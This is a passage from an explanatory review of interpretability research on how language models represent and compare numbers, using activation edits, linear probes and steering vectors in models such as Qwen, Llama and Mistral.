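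A single linear readout could therefore give the answer, but the model's neurons compute it in two stages. In the MLP of layer 14, some neurons compare the numbers only within a limited range, and others respond when the numbers fall in a particular range. Neurons in the next layer combine these local results to indicate which number is larger over the whole range, and their output forms one direction that carries the answer. The researchers identified six important neurons in each layer. Holding these twelve at their original values made edits to the plane much less effective.

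### Changing the winner but not the number

Suppose the prompt asks for the maximum of 12 and 61, and the model answers 61. The experimenters also run a prompt with 99 and 61, then copy the component along the size direction u from the activation for 99 into the activation for 12. On a log₂ scale, this raises the represented size of 12 from 3.6 to 6.6, above the 5.9 for 61, and the model now answers 12.

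The model does not answer 99, even though the copied size came from that number. At this stage it is determining which position holds the larger number, and it gets the digits for its answer from the prompt later, so even a perfectly accurate edit to the size direction could not make it write 99.

The table shows how often each edit made the model write the smaller number in full, across 400 held-out cases. In the first results column, the experimenters changed the first number between the two prompts, and in the second column they changed the second number.

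| What they copied | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| Size direction at the changed number, layer 13 | 94.0% | 78.5% |
| Whole vector at the changed number, layer 13 | 0.3% | 11.5% |
| Plane of both sizes at the second number, layer 14 | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| Whole vector at the second number, layer 14 | 82.5% | 11.5% |
| Answer direction at the second number, layer 15 | 100.0% | 65.0% |

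The edit in the second row scored only 11.5% because the whole vector encodes digits as well as size, so copying it can also change the digits of the answer. When the experimenters copied it from 70 into 33, for example, the model answered 30. Qwen has one token per digit, and the edit replaced the activation for the final 3 but not the first. When scored on the first digit alone, the same edit succeeded 98% of the time, so it nearly always changed the winner. Editing the size direction changes the winner without corrupting the digits.

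It is harder to explain why copying the whole vector worked only 0.3% of the time, or 7.2% when scored on the first digit. The whole vector includes the component along u, which works 94% of the time by itself, so something else in the vector must counteract u. Because the researchers trained u to produce exactly this change in the answer, u could also be one of the shortcuts that distributed alignment search sometimes finds, as they acknowledge.

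The evidence is stronger at the second number. The size direction there is the axis along which the activations vary most, so it was not trained to change the answer. It still changed the answer as intended 78.5% of the time. When the first number changed, copying the two-dimensional plane in layer 14 also did almost as well as copying all 3,584 dimensions (81.0% against 82.5%).

Hindupur and colleagues claim only that these directions are sufficient to change the answer, since the model might still be able to compare numbers in another way without them. Their pairs always had different first digits and were more than 10 apart, so the edits do not show that the model uses the size directions to compare closer numbers. It can tell that 57 is larger than 52, for example, but it might do this using the digits instead. Llama 3 8B's mistakes on pairs that differed only in the hundreds digit suggest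 that other models may also compare numbers differently.

With three numbers, Qwen repeats part of the process. At the second number and again at the third, it computes whether that number is the largest so far and stores the result along one direction. An attention head in layer 20 then combines the results at the end of the prompt. Here the researchers measured shifts in the logits because their edits seldom changed the final answer. They did not work out how the model uses the position of the largest number to produce the number it writes.

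### Sizes that models fail to report

A model can store sizes accurately and still compare them badly. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models got 50% to 70% right, where guessing would give 50%. A linear probe on their activations picked the larger number in 93.5% to 98.9% of cases. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation.

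The researchers also trained probes to read each number's size. In Mistral 7B, the typical error was 2.3% on artificial prompts and 19% on scientific papers. An error of 2.3% is small enough for most comparisons, but it exceeds half a unit for numbers above about 22, so rounding the probe's estimate would often give the wrong whole number.

The gap may exist partly because the information becomes readable too late. Probes for numbers in scientific notation were most accurate near the end of the model, where few layers remain to use the information. Models whose first three layers could be probed more accurately also gave better answers. Some errors occurred simply because Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B nearly always chose the second number. More examples in the prompt improved the results.

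Fine-tuning on the task raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%. Also training the models to make the comparison easier for a probe to read raised it to 94.8%, though Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse with this extra training. Yuchi and colleagues did not edit any activations while the models answered, so their probes do not show which size information the models use.

Cacioli tested such an edit by adding a vector along the size direction while models compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". The edit worked best in different layers from those where size was easiest to read. In layer 5 of Llama 3 8B, it changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as edits along random directions, and stronger edits had larger effects. In layer 23, where distances between numbers followed the logarithm most closely, it had little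 more effect than a random edit. The direction itself is uncertain because Cacioli fitted it to 26 numbers in a 4,096-dimensional space, where a perfect fit is always possible.

### Choosing between 15 and 17

In *When Every Choice Is Correct* (November 2026), Huang and Liu asked Qwen3-4B to pick a number from 1 to 30 and edited the activation of one neuron in MLP layer 29. The activation sets how much of one fixed vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. They chose the neuron for its influence on the answer 17 and do not present it as encoding number size.

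The effect depends on the dose. They tested two neurons separately, with a positive and a negative dose on each of 18 prompts. In 70 of the 72 cases, the odds of 17 against 23 moved in the predicted direction, and in the other two the change was too small to count.

The answer itself changed much less often. On one prompt, the model gave 17 a probability of 60% and 15 a probability of 40%. As the dose to the layer-29 neuron increased, the odds shifted gradually towards 15. The written answer was still 17 at 0.875 times the standard dose and became 15 at the full dose. The same edit increased the odds of 17 relative to 23, so a vector can make a number more likely relative to one alternative and still cause the model to output a different one.

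Huang and Liu chose this prompt because it was the only one in their tests where an edit changed the most likely answer. Across all 18 prompts, the same dose reduced the odds of 17 against 15 by about a quarter on average. On this prompt it reduced them by about a third, from 1.5:1 to just under 1:1, making 15 more likely than 17. On a typical prompt, one of the two numbers was hundreds of millions of times more likely than the other. On a new prompt, they measured the odds for the second digit after the model had written a 1. A slightly stronger dose lowered the odds of 7 against 5 from about 56,000:1 to about 39,000:1, and the model still answered 17.
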